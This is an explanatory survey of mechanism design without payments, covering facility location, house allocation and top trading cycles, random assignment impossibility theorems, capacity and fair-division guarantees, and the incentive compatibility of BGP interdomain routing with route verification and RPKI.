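If the sites are on a line but the server need not be, the same idea works without a coin. *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (Gomes, Klumper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radio antenna that serves a road but does not have to stand on it. For the five sites, the server would stand beside the point 5, at a distance of 5 from the line. Each site's squared distance to the server is the average of its squared distances to the lowest and highest reports. A lie can only move those two reports further from the site's true position, so lying never helps. The ratio is again √2, lower than any honest rule can achieve with the server on the line, even using chance.

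With many agents in a plane, much less is possible. Gomes and colleagues place equal groups at the corners of a triangle with sides of 17.3, so each corner is 10 from the centre. Wherever the server goes, its expected distance from at least one corner is at least 10. They then spread that corner's group around a circle of radius 17.3 centred on the corner, which passes through the other two corners. If the agents move one at a time, then under an honest rule no move can bring the server closer to the corner on average, so its expected distance from the corner stays at least 10. But with enough agents on the circle, one is always almost directly opposite the server, at a distance of about 17.3 plus the server's distance from the corner. The expected largest distance is therefore at least about 27.3, while the best possible is 17.3, so the ratio is at least 1.577. Nguyễn and colleagues and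 Barak and Talgam-Cohen independently raised this lower bound to about 1.605.

The best rule for this problem is still far from that limit. Nguyễn and colleagues' rule has a ratio of about 1.984 for 100 agents, compared with 1.99 for the older rule it improves on. In spaces of many dimensions, almost no improvement is possible, because Hastings and Ivkov (2026) prove in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* that no ratio below 2 can hold for every number of agents and dimensions.

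How bad this is depends on what the designer measures. Barak and Talgam-Cohen use the largest of the agents' expected distances. For the five sites, a coin toss between 0 and 10 gives every site an expected distance of exactly 5, which is the best possible. The usual measure is the expected value of the largest distance. Whichever end is chosen, the site at the other end is 10 away, so the same coin toss has a ratio of 2 by that measure. The first measure seems more sensible if the operator moves the server every day, and the second if the server stays where it lands. In a plane, the best ratio by the first measure is about 1.598, but it also approaches 2 as the number of dimensions grows.

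For total distance, the best deterministic rule in the plane takes the medians of the east-west and north-south positions, which gives a ratio of √2. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, lowers this to 4/π, or about 1.273, by choosing the direction of the axes at random first. In 2025 Gravin and Jia showed that the version with fixed axes has a ratio of at most 1.547 in any number of dimensions.

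With two servers, each agent uses the nearer one, and the ratio of every deterministic strategyproof rule grows with the number of agents. Suppose one agent is at 0, 98 are at 1 and one is at 1,000. Putting servers at the lowest and highest reports is strategyproof but gives a total distance of 98, while servers at 1 and 1,000 would give 1. In 2010 Lu and colleagues avoided this growth with a rule that picks one agent at random and then a second with probability proportional to its distance from the first, which has a ratio of 4. *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, 2026) lowers the ratio to 11/3 by mixing this rule with one that picks a pair of agents with probability proportional to the distance between them. *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (Jia, 2026) tunes the mixture for a line and gets 3.519.

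For three servers on a line, nobody had an honest rule with a fixed ratio until 2026. Jia's rule has a ratio of 6. It picks three reports with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between them, so among the five sites it is 24 times as likely to pick 0, 6 and 10 as 0, 1 and 2. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives a similar rule with a ratio of 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discovered and proved it, while the authors supplied the questions and checked the results. Both rules stop being honest with four servers.

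### Priority orders and top trading cycles

Preferences are restricted in a different way when agents divide items and each cares only about its own. Jobs that need several resources in fixed proportions are a separate case. Suppose three researchers, Ann, Bill and Carol, each need one of three machines, P, Q and R. Ann is indifferent between the two assignments that give her P, so some rankings of the six possible assignments are ruled out for her. Ann and Bill rank the machines P, Q, R from best to worst, and Carol ranks them Q, R, P.

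An obvious rule is to satisfy as many first choices as possible and break ties alphabetically. Ann gets P, Carol gets Q, and Bill is left with R. But if Bill claims Q is his favourite, he wins the tie with Carol and gets Q.

Under a *priority order*, also known as serial dictatorship, the agents choose one after another. If Ann chooses first, Bill second and Carol third, they get P, Q and R. An agent's report doesn't affect what earlier agents took, and it gets its favourite of the remaining machines, so lying cannot help. When nobody is indifferent between two machines, the result is also *efficient*, meaning that no other assignment makes someone better off without making anyone worse off.

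A priority order works less well if the agents already own the items. Suppose Ann owns Q, Bill owns R and Carol owns P. If Bill chooses first and Carol second, Ann ends up with R, which she likes less than Q, so she would rather not take part. The *top trading cycles* rule solves this problem. Each agent points at the owner of its favourite item. Since everyone points at someone, the arrows must form a cycle. Each agent in the cycle takes its favourite item and leaves, and the remaining agents repeat the procedure.

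Here Ann and Bill both point at Carol, who points at Ann. Ann and Carol swap, so each gets her first choice, and Bill keeps R. The lie that worked before no longer helps Bill, because if he claims to prefer Q and points at Ann, she and Carol still swap.

*Allocations without Money* (Kesselheim, 2018) proves that this holds in general. Suppose an honest agent trades in the third round. The agents who left in the first two rounds never pointed at it, so no other report could have broken up their cycles or got it one of their items. In the third round it gets its favourite of the remaining items. Nobody ends up with an item worse than their own, because an agent can always point at itself. Kesselheim also shows that the result is the only assignment that no group of agents could improve on by trading among themselves. In 1994 Jinpeng Ma proved that, if nobody is indifferent between items, no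 other rule is strategyproof, efficient and guaranteed to leave nobody with an item worse than their own.

Some kidney patients have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible, and top trading cycles could arrange exchanges between such pairs. But nobody can force a donor to go through with an operation after their own relative has received a kidney, so all the operations in a cycle have to happen at the same time, which can be a problem when cycles are long. Kesselheim therefore describes a rule for two-way swaps only. Among all ways to arrange the largest possible number of swaps, it keeps those that include the first pair on a priority list, if there are any, then does the same for the second pair, and so on. A pair cannot get into a swap by hiding some of its compatible partners.

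### Honesty, efficiency and equal treatment

Priority orders treat people unequally, since Ann gets P and Bill doesn't, although they rank the machines the same way. The usual remedy is to draw the order at random, which economists call *random priority*. It is still strategyproof, because honesty is best under every order, and it gives agents with the same preferences the same chance of getting each machine.

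But random priority can waste value. Suppose all three researchers rank the machines P, Q, R. Ann values them at 10, 9 and 0, while Bill and Carol value them at 10, 1 and 0. Random priority gives each researcher a one-in-three chance of each machine, which is worth about 6.3 to Ann and 3.7 to each of the others. If Ann simply got Q, and Bill and Carol tossed a coin for P, she would have 9 and they would have 5 each on average. All three would be better off, but arranging this requires information about how strongly each of them prefers one machine to another, which they could misreport.

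Lin Zhou (1990), in *On a Conjecture by Gale about One-Sided Matching Problems*, proved that there is no way around this. Suppose at least three agents divide as many items, one each, and the rule may use lotteries and ask for values. No such rule has all three of the following properties:

- It is strategyproof.
- It is efficient before the draw, so no other lottery would give someone a higher expected value and nobody a lower one.
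- It gives agents with identical values the same expected value.

A rule can combine any two of strategyproofness, efficiency and equal treatment of equals. A fixed priority order is strategyproof and efficient when nobody is indifferent between items, and random priority is strategyproof and treats equals equally. Giving everyone the same budget of play money to buy chances of each item is efficient and treats equals equally, but agents can then gain by misreporting their values.

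A designer might settle for less efficiency and use only the rankings. *A New Solution to the Random Assignment Problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) showed that the conflict remains even then. Suppose Ann and Bill rank four machines P, Q, R, S, and Carol and Dan rank them Q, P, S, R. Under random priority, each of them gets their first choice with probability 5/12, their second with 1/12, their third with 5/12 and their last with 1/12. Now suppose instead that Ann and Bill toss a coin for P, with the loser getting R, while Carol and Dan toss one for Q, with the loser getting S. Each would then have a one-half chance of their first choice and a one-half chance of their third, which is better for everyone, whatever values lie behind the rankings.

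The waste arises even though every order leads to an efficient assignment. If Ann and Bill choose first, one of them takes Q, and if Carol and Dan choose first, one of them takes P. Before the draw, all four would prefer to rule out both outcomes.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a lottery *ordinally efficient* if no improvement of this kind is possible. They proved that with four or more agents and as many items, no rule based on rankings is ordinally efficient, strategyproof and fair, where fair means that agents with the same ranking get the same chances. Strategyproof here means that honesty is best for every set of values that fits the agent's ranking. With three agents, random priority has all three properties.

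They also proposed a rule that gives up some honesty instead, the *probabilistic serial* rule. It treats each item as one unit of probability. All agents draw on their favourite item at the same speed and move to their next choice when it runs out. In the example with four machines, this produces the two coin tosses. Barak and Talgam-Cohen note that under this rule, no agent prefers another's chances to its own, which random priority does not always achieve.

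The original three rankings show how an agent can exploit it. Ann and Bill rank the machines P, Q, R, and Carol ranks them Q, R, P. If Ann is honest, she gets P with probability 1/2, Q with 1/6 and R with 1/3. If she claims to prefer Q to P, she and Carol share Q while Bill alone draws on P, so some of P is left when Q runs out. She then gets P with probability 1/4, Q with 1/2 and R with 1/4. If the machines are worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, the lie raises her expected value from 6.5 to 7.

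The conflict is strongest when every item is unique. In 2010 Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima proved that random priority and the probabilistic serial rule give nearly the same chances when there are many copies of each kind of item. A cluster with thousands of machines of each kind can therefore use random priority to keep reporting honest and lose very little ordinal efficiency. It can still lose a lot of value if users differ in how strongly they prefer one kind of machine to another, because rankings do not record the strength of a preference.

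## How much is lost when scarce capacity is given out without payments?

Strength of preference matters most when there is only one kind of good and not enough of it. Suppose ten users want the same network slot. Each wants to get it and is indifferent about which of the other nine gets it instead. With preferences this restricted, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, and its conclusion doesn't hold here.

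For example, suppose Ann, Bill and Carol sit in a circle in that order and tell the operator whether their traffic is urgent. A user gets the slot if the next person in the circle says "urgent" and the one after that says "not urgent". At most one user can qualify, nobody's answer affects their own chance, and any of the three can win, so the rule is strategyproof and has no dictator. But it fails to give the slot to users with urgent traffic. If only Ann's traffic is urgent, the slot goes to Carol, and if everyone's is, nobody gets it.

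Hartline and Roughgarden attribute the weakness of mechanisms without transfers to results that build on Arrow's theorem. For a scarce slot, a simpler argument proves that these mechanisms are limited and shows by how much.

### Why a user's own report cannot change its chance

With the other users' reports fixed, let x(r) be the probability that Ann gets the slot if she reports the value r. If the slot is worth v to her, her expected value from reporting r is v · x(r). Suppose that x(10) is 0.2 and x(50) is 0.3. If Ann's true value is 10, she will report 50 to raise her expected value from 2 to 3. If x(10) were larger than x(50), she would report 10 when her true value was 50. A strategyproof rule must therefore give her the same chance for every positive report. Only a report of zero can change that chance, because a user who doesn't value the slot doesn't care whether she gets it.

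Payments remove this restriction. Hartline and Roughgarden use a formula of Roger Myerson's for what an agent with value v must pay if honesty is to be worthwhile:

payment = v · x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

If Ann gets the slot only when she reports more than 4, the formula gives a payment of v − (v − 4) = 4, which is the second price. If the payment is zero for every v, x must be constant. The formula also holds for rules that are only incentive-compatible, with x averaged over the other users' honest reports, so without payments this average must be constant too.

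The restriction remains when goods arrive one at a time and agents bid on each as it comes. *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities* (2020) shows that under a strategy-proof rule, an agent's chance of getting an item cannot depend on how much it bids, as long as the bid is positive.

### The loss with k slots and n users

Suppose an operator has k identical slots, each of n users wants one, and every value is 1. The users' chances add up to at most k, so at least one user, say Ann, has a chance of at most k/n. Now raise Ann's value to M and leave the others at 1. Her chance stays the same. The best possible surplus is now M + k − 1, but the rule's average surplus is at most

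M · k/n + (k − k/n).

With one slot, ten users and M = 1,000, the expected value is 100 + 0.9 = 100.9 out of a possible 1,000. As M grows, the share approaches k/n, so no rule without payments can guarantee a larger share.

A lottery guarantees exactly this share. It gives each user a slot with probability k/n, so its average surplus is k/n times the sum of all the values, which is at least k/n times the sum of the k highest. Hartline and Roughgarden state, without giving the details, that no rule without payments can do significantly better than a factor of order n/k. By the argument above, no such rule can improve on the lottery's guarantee at all. With burned payments, the worst-case factor falls to the order of 1 + log(n/k).

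The loss is small when capacity nearly meets demand. A lottery for nine slots among ten users always gets at least 90% of the surplus. The typical loss is also much smaller than the worst-case loss. Suppose ten users compete for one slot, and their values are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which large values are rare. A lottery then yields 1 on average, while the highest of the ten values averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. The lottery therefore gets about 34% of the surplus, compared with 10% in the worst case.

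An operator who knows something about the users from another source can do better, because the proof only limits what an operator can learn by asking them. For example, an operator who knows that Ann runs an emergency phone line can give her the slot.

It also assumes that Ann's 1,000 and Bill's 1 are on the same scale. Guo and Conitzer (2010), in *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors*, point out that without payments, doubling all of an agent's values would not change its behaviour under any rule. They therefore scale each agent's values to add up to 1. With a single good, everyone who wants it then has a value of 1, and every rule that hands it out is optimal. The loss from a lottery therefore depends on whether users' values have a common measure, such as what an hour's delay costs each user.

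### How a second good helps

Once the other agents' reports are fixed, a strategyproof rule in effect offers an agent a menu and gives it the option it likes best. With one good, every agent picks the largest chance of getting it, so the choice doesn't show how much the agent needs it. With two goods, such as processor time and storage, the menu can offer more of one in return for less of the other, and the choice shows which the agent needs more.

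Guo and Conitzer studied two agents who share several divisible goods. Each agent's values add up to 1, half of a good is worth half as much as all of it, and the designer knows nothing about the agents in advance. Splitting every good evenly gives each agent a value of 0.5, for a total of 1. No allocation can give a total above 2, so an even split always achieves at least half of the best possible total.

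Suppose Ann values the processors at 1 and the storage at 0, while Bill values them at 0.51 and 0.49. The best division gives Ann the processors and Bill the storage, for a surplus of 1.49. A simple rule that gives neither a reason to lie is to toss a coin and let the winner choose one good, leaving the other for the loser. If Ann wins, the surplus is 1.49. If Bill wins, he takes the processors because they are worth 0.02 more to him, and the surplus is only 0.51. The average surplus is 1, or 67% of the best.

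Guo and Conitzer improve on this by giving the winner of the coin toss a budget of play money. The more the winner buys of a good, the higher its price. The whole budget buys all of one good, but half the budget buys about 72% of it. Bill now spends about half on each good and leaves Ann more than a quarter of the processors. The average surplus rises to 1.24, or 83% of the maximum. Reporting honestly is still the best strategy, because an agent's report matters only when that agent wins the toss, and the rule then buys what the agent reported wanting.

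For two goods, this rule always gets at least 82.8% of the best surplus. Guo and Conitzer solved a large set of inequalities on a computer and found that no strategyproof rule that hands out everything can guarantee more than 84.1%. Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, used finer steps to lower this limit to within a billionth of 5/6 (about 83.3%), and constructed a rule that reaches 5/6. Cheung also showed that a rule that sometimes leaves part of a good unused can guarantee slightly more than 5/6.

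Play money works much less well when there are many goods. Suppose Ann wants only the first of 1,000 goods, while Bill wants all of them but values the first 7.4 times as much as any other. If Bill wins the toss, he spends his whole budget on the first good, which gives him less than 1% of the value he places on all the goods, and Ann gets 999 goods that are worthless to her. The surplus is then about 0.01. If Ann wins, it is 1.99, so the average is about half of the best possible. Guo and Conitzer proved that every rule with rising prices falls to one half of the best surplus in this way as the number of goods grows.

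### Withholding goods to keep agents honest

Later work got above one half by throwing some of the goods away. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency*, begin with the *proportionally fair* division, which for two agents maximises the product of their values. Their rule, Partial Allocation, then gives Ann a fraction of her part equal to Bill's value for his part, gives Bill a fraction of his part equal to Ann's value for hers, and discards the rest.

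If Ann needs only processors and Bill values both goods equally, the fair division gives Ann the processors, worth 1 to her, and Bill the storage, worth 0.5 to him. Ann then keeps half of the processors and Bill keeps all of the storage, so each ends up with a value of 0.5.

Each agent's final value is the product of the two agents' values in the fair division, which the rule maximises. If Ann lies, the rule maximises the wrong product, so the true product, and with it her final value, cannot be larger than if she had been honest. Honesty is best here for much the same reason as in VCG, except that Ann loses processors instead of paying money. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012) develops this link between discarded goods and money payments.

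Partial Allocation does badly when both agents want the same things. If their values are identical, each gets half of everything in the fair division and then loses half of that, whereas an even split would be optimal. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, in *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money*, therefore compute both allocations and use whichever gives the larger surplus. Choosing between two honest rules usually gives agents a new reason to lie. Here it doesn't, because each agent gets the larger of 0.5 and the product of the two agents' values for their shares in the fair division, and an honest report maximizes that product. The combined rule guarantees two thirds of the best surplus for any number of goods.

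Most of the remaining loss comes from the discarded goods. The proportionally fair division itself always reaches at least 93.3% of the best surplus for two agents, but agents could gain by lying if the rule handed out that division in full.

Cheung raised the guarantee from 66.7% to 67.8% by mixing the combined rule with versions of Partial Allocation that favour one agent or the other. Cheung's was the latest result that Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) listed when they reviewed this line of work in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*.

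| Two agents share | Best guarantee of a strategyproof rule | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two goods, all handed out | 83.33% | 83.33% |
| Two goods, some may go unused | 83.37% | 86.44% |
| Any number of goods, some may go unused | 67.78% | 86.44% |

The last row uses the limit for two goods, which still applies because all the other goods might be worthless to both agents. This limit leaves a wide gap, and the computer method used to find it becomes too large to run with three or more goods.

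### More than two agents

The guarantees get worse as more agents join. When each agent's values for m goods add up to 1, splitting every good evenly yields a surplus of 1, and no allocation can yield more than m. An even split therefore guarantees 1/m of the best surplus. Cole and colleagues cite a proof that no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than this if the number of agents is unlimited.

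The result is similar when each agent gets exactly one item. Suppose 100 agents share 100 items. Ten specialists each want a different single item and value it at 1. The other 90 agents value every item at about 0.01 but slightly prefer the ten that the specialists want. The best assignment gives the specialists their items, for a surplus of about 10.9. Under random priority, the first ten or so agents to choose take those items, and most of them are not specialists, so the average surplus is only about 1.5. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014) proved that with n agents and n items, random priority achieves a share of the best possible surplus of order 1/√n in the worst case. No truthful rule does better by more than a constant factor, even if honesty only has to be each agent's best choice on average over the rule's own random choices.

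Agents can do better when the designer measures each one against its own fair share instead of targeting surplus. Partial Allocation works for any number of agents, and Bei and colleagues note that it gives each of them at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the value they would get from the proportionally fair division. If the designer hands out the fair division in full, an agent can gain by lying, but can at most double its value. Bei and colleagues also give rules that discard less than Partial Allocation and leave smaller gains from lying than the full division does.

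Strategyproof rules come much closer to the fair division when many agents compete for every good. Cole and colleagues give the example of Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, where citizens bought vouchers and bid them for shares in 1,491 state firms. Another of their strategyproof rules gives everyone at least 10/11 of their fair value if all agents have the same budget of play money and every good would sell for at least ten times that budget.

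Fairness is harder to combine with honesty when goods cannot be divided. An agent's *maximin share* is the most it could secure by sorting the goods into one bundle per agent and receiving the worst bundle. *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (2024) cites a proof that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee everyone more than half of this share. *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (2026) shows that with lotteries, the best possible guarantee is two thirds for two agents, at most 6/7 for three, and at most 9/10 for four or more. The 9/10 limit holds even if everyone is publicly known to rank the goods in the same order, so the difficulty is again in learning how strong the preferences are.

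### When values are random

All these guarantees have to hold for the worst possible values. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, instead assume that every agent's value for every item is drawn independently from the same distribution, and compare average surpluses. With two agents, a strategyproof rule can always get at least 85.4% of the best surplus, and for some distributions no strategyproof rule can get more. In their hardest example, most items are worth 0 or 1 to an agent and a few are worth a great deal. If Ann chooses first, she takes some items that are worth 1 to her without knowing that Bill values them far more. For any number of agents, a strategyproof rule can get about 74.5%.

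If the rule only has to be incentive-compatible, the loss of surplus can be made as small as desired. Halpern and colleagues construct such a rule, and when there are many items, it almost always leaves no agent preferring another's items to its own. With a single slot, by contrast, relaxing strategyproofness gained nothing. An agent who wants many items has to reveal which of them matter most to it, and an operator who gives out the same slot every day can use this by limiting repeated requests.

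## Will networks announce their routes honestly if nobody pays them to?

An operator with a slot can decide who gets it, but nobody assigns routes across the Internet. The Internet consists of *autonomous systems*, networks that each belong to one organisation, such as an access provider, a university or a large company. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counted 78,756 of them in June. Most pairs of networks have no direct link, so traffic usually crosses several, and each network has to learn from its neighbours which destinations they can reach. They all do this with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which works as follows for a single destination D.

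1. D tells its neighbours that they can reach it directly.
2. Each network looks at the latest route that each neighbour has announced, discards any route that already contains the network itself, and picks the one it likes best.
3. It sends its traffic to that neighbour, adds itself to the front of the route and announces the result to its own neighbours.
4. Whenever a neighbour announces something new, the network repeats steps 2 and 3.

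Nothing in these steps checks whether an announcement is true.

### Routing as a game

Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008), in *Interdomain Routing and Games*, treat each network as an agent that ranks all possible routes from itself to D and knows only its own ranking. The game has infinitely many rounds. In each round some of the networks act, and messages may be delayed, but not forever. A network's payoff is the value of the route it ends up with, or zero if its route never settles. An outcome is stable if no network would rather switch to another neighbour, given the routes its neighbours are using. This makes it a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in which each network picks one neighbour.

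Some networks have no stable outcome. Suppose Ann, Bill and Carol run networks A, B and C, which are all linked to each other and to D. ABD means the route from A through B to D. Ann likes ABD best, then AD. Bill likes BCD best, then BD. Carol likes CAD best, then CD. Each ranks every other route last.

If everyone starts with the direct link, Ann hears about BD and switches to ABD. Then Bill hears about CD and switches to BCD. Ann can no longer have ABD, so she goes back to AD. Carol now switches to CAD, Bill loses BCD and goes back to BD, and Ann can switch to ABD again, so the cycle never ends. If Ann were settled on ABD, Bill would have to be on BD, which he accepts only when Carol is not on CD. Carol would then have to be on CAD, which requires Ann to be on AD.

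This ring is an example of a *dispute wheel*. Each network in a dispute wheel has its own route to D, but it could also go to the next network in the ring and follow that network's own route, and it likes this second route at least as much. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong proved that if the links and rankings contain no such ring, a condition called *no dispute wheel*, there is exactly one stable outcome and BGP always reaches it. Networks that always prefer shorter routes cannot form a dispute wheel, because each network's own route would have to be longer than the next one's all the way round the ring, which is impossible.

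Real networks care about contracts as well as length. A customer pays a provider for connectivity, while two *peers* carry traffic for each other's customers free of charge. In 2001 Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford described three conditions that these contracts make natural:

- No network is indirectly its own provider.
- Every network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers, and routes through its peers to routes through its providers.
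- A network announces routes through its peers and providers only to its customers. It announces routes through its customers to everyone.

The third condition holds because a network that carried traffic between two of its providers would have to pay both. Together, the Gao-Rexford conditions rule out dispute wheels.

### A lie that pays, and how to stop it

Without the link between C and D, Carol still likes CAD best, and CABD becomes her second choice. There is no longer a dispute wheel, and if everyone is honest, Bill uses BD, Ann uses ABD and Carol has to settle for CABD.

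Carol can do better by telling Bill that she has a direct route, CD. Bill believes he can have BCD, his favourite, and announces it. Ann ranks ABCD below AD, so she switches to AD, and Carol gets CAD. Bill's traffic really travels from B to C to A to D. The absence of a dispute wheel is therefore not enough to make BGP incentive-compatible. The Gao-Rexford conditions are not enough either, since they all hold here if, for example, Bill buys connectivity from Ann, Carol buys it from both of them, and D buys it from Ann and Bill.

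The lie works because Bill prefers BCD to BD, but Ann would rather he used BD. Feigenbaum, Ramachandran and Schapira had shown in 2006 that no network gains by lying if there is no dispute wheel and neighbours never disagree in this way. The second condition is called *policy consistency*. Levin and colleagues consider it a very severe restriction, and replace it with a check on announcements.

Under *route verification*, a network can tell whether a neighbour's announced route is available to that neighbour, and ignores the announcement if not. Bill would find that D never offered Carol a route, and would stay on BD. Carol could still misrepresent her ranking, withhold routes, tell different neighbours different things, or announce one available route while using another. The main theorem is that none of this gets her a better route if there is no dispute wheel and every network verifies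 routes. Under those conditions, BGP is incentive-compatible in *ex-post Nash equilibrium*, which means that following the protocol is best for each network if the others follow it too, whatever the links are and however the others rank their routes. This is a weaker requirement than strategyproofness, but it doesn't depend on what anyone believes, unlike the vote among three networks that believed all rankings equally likely.

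The proof traces the changes that a successful lie must cause. If a network gains, its new route was not available when everyone was honest, so some other network on that route must have changed its choice. That network preferred its honest route and must have lost it because a network further along changed too, and so on. Since there are finitely many networks, the chain eventually returns to one it has already visited. In the example, it runs from Carol to Ann to Bill and back to Carol. Such a ring is a dispute wheel if all the routes in it exist. Carol's lie worked because CD did not exist. With route verification, she could announce CD only if she had the link, but adding that link gives the original network, which the theorem excludes because it has a dispute wheel.

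Under the same conditions, no coalition can get a better route for one member without giving another member a worse one. Since the coalition may include everyone, the stable outcome is also efficient. But the theorem does not cover coalitions whose members pay each other, since members who gain could then compensate those who lose.

### Why the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not forbid this

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out honest route announcements in BGP, even though BGP has many possible outcomes, no dictator and no payments between agents for honesty. The theorem assumes that agents can rank outcomes in any order and make any report they like. Here each network ranks only its own routes, the no-dispute-wheel condition excludes some combinations of rankings, and verification blocks some false reports.

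Replacing strategyproofness with ex-post Nash equilibrium would not have been enough on its own, because the revelation principle could turn a protocol that made honesty best for every combination of rankings into a strategyproof rule. Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2007) prove in *The Strategic Justification for BGP* that no "reasonable" protocol that settles on routes for every possible set of rankings can be incentive-compatible. BGP avoids this result because it does not settle for some rankings, such as those in the original ring of Ann, Bill and Carol.

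### Honest routes can still be bad for the group

Suppose Ann can reach D only through Bill. Bill values BD at 2 and BCD at 1, Ann values ABD at 1 and ABCD at 100, and Carol's route CD is worth 1 to her. Bill picks BD, and the total value is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If he used BCD, the total would be 1 + 100 + 1 = 102. Ann would pay Bill to switch, but BGP has no way to arrange the payment. We can make the loss as large as we like by raising Ann's value for ABCD.

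A central planner who knew all the rankings could find the better routes in this example, but not in general. One simple method for n networks is to find the single most valuable route that any network could have, give that network its route, and connect the others in whatever way works. No network can get more than this one does, so the method always achieves at least 1/n of the best total. Levin and colleagues show that it is hard to do much better, even under the Gao-Rexford conditions:

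- No fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of n^(1/2 − ε), for any ε above 0, unless P = NP.
- No fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of n^(1 − ε) unless P = ZPP, as the paper has it. The result on cliques that the proof relies on uses a different condition, NP = ZPP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP without error.
- If each network knows only its own ranking, guaranteeing a factor of n^(1 − ε) takes an amount of communication that grows exponentially with n, whatever the answer to these questions about algorithms.

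In the proof of the first two bounds, many senders reach D through one shared network, which can use only one onward route. Each sender has a partner network and wants the route to pass through its own partner, but not through the partner of any sender it is incompatible with. Satisfying as many senders as possible means finding the largest group of mutually compatible senders. This is the clique problem, which is hard even to approximate. For the third bound, there are n senders and the shared network has 2^(n/2) onward routes, of which each sender likes some. With 100 senders that is about 10^15 routes, and the senders may have to compare enormous lists of the routes they like to find one they all share.

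These worst cases involve very elaborate rankings. Operators who rank routes by a few simple rules may do much better, and Levin and colleagues leave open the problem of finding realistic settings where a good total is achievable.

### Networks that want more traffic

The theorem assumes that a network cares only about where its own traffic goes. But customers pay their providers, so a provider may also want to attract traffic. *Rationality and Traffic Attraction* (Goldberg, Halevi and colleagues, 2008) adds the value of incoming traffic to each network's payoff and finds that verification is then not enough to ensure honest announcements.

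Suppose Carol has two routes and values CD at 1 and CAD at 10. She earns 100 if her customer Bill sends his traffic through her. Bill prefers BCD to his own link BD, and BD to BCAD.

| Carol tells Bill | Carol uses | Bill sends his traffic | Carol's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | CAD | directly to D | 10 |
| CD | CD | to Carol | 101 |
| CD | CAD | to Carol | 110 |

The lie in the last row passes verification because D really did offer Carol the route CD. Bill could send test packets to find out where his traffic goes, but Carol can send those along CD and everything else through Ann. A reliable check therefore needs test packets that look like ordinary traffic, and such checks usually take more resources as traffic grows. Tracing the route securely also requires every network on it to take part.

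Goldberg and colleagues looked for conditions on rankings and announcements under which networks would again gain nothing by lying. One is *policy consistency*, which this example violates because Carol prefers CAD to CD while Bill would rather she used CD. A stricter one is *next-hop policy*, under which a network cares only which neighbour it sends traffic to. If Bill had such a policy, nothing Carol said about the rest of her route could change his choice.

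They also restrict what networks announce. Under *consistent export*, a network that announces a route to a neighbour also announces every route it likes at least as much. Under *all-or-nothing export*, a network announces to each neighbour either all its routes or none. They also consider a weaker check called *loop verification*, in which a network raises the alarm if it hears of a route that falsely includes it, and the liar suffers a penalty that outweighs any gain.

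The table shows which combinations restore honesty, always assuming no dispute wheel.

| What a network wants besides a good route | Rankings | Announcements | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More traffic, however it arrives | next-hop policy everywhere | all-or-nothing | none |
| More traffic, however it arrives | policy consistency everywhere | consistent | route verification |
| Traffic from its customers over their direct links | Gao-Rexford and policy consistency everywhere, plus next-hop policy for those customers towards providers and peers | consistent | loop or route verification |
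| Traffic that arrives by any particular path | next-hop policy everywhere | all-or-nothing | loop or route verification |

Next-hop policies still need a check because a network can gain by announcing a false route. Suppose Carol wants Bill's traffic over their direct link, but Bill prefers to go through Ed, who in turn prefers to go through Carol. If Carol tells Ed the truth, Bill's traffic reaches her through Ed, and if she tells Ed nothing, it bypasses her. So she falsely tells Ed that her route is CBD, which goes through Bill. Ed adopts it and announces ECBD to Bill, who sees his own network in the route and discards it as a loop. Bill's only remaining route is the direct link to Carol.

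Goldberg and colleagues call the restrictions on rankings unrealistic, and all-or-nothing export often conflicts with the third Gao-Rexford condition, under which a network announces some routes to its providers and withholds others. Even when the conditions hold, the guarantees in the last two rows rule out gains only from lies that lead to a stable outcome, and a network may still do best by withholding routes. For example, a provider that wants its customers' traffic to arrive over their direct links can do best by announcing nothing to its peers and providers. If every network did that, peers could not reach each other's customers.

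### What today's systems verify

Levin and colleagues argue that BGP works fairly well without verification because a network needs to know a lot to profit from lying about an unavailable route. Carol needed to know Ann's and Bill's rankings and the links between them, and she would also need to keep others from tracing her route. Operators have still been adding checks, mostly to stop mistakes and attacks.

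The most widespread check covers only the end of the route. Through the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which networks may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. According to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), matching records covered 70.3% of announced address blocks in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier. A typical valid announcement reached 596 of the routers that feed public monitoring projects, compared with two for a typical invalid one.

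Signed records only help when networks check them. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between several hundred and just over three thousand networks do so. Invalid routes rarely spread, so these probably include many of the networks that pass on the most routes. Patchy checking can also hide an attack from its victim. If Ann's neighbour rejects a false route, she never hears of it, but a network further along may accept it and divert her traffic. Chen and colleagues estimate that such hidden diversions would succeed in 14.1% of the combinations of victim, destination and attacker that they modelled.

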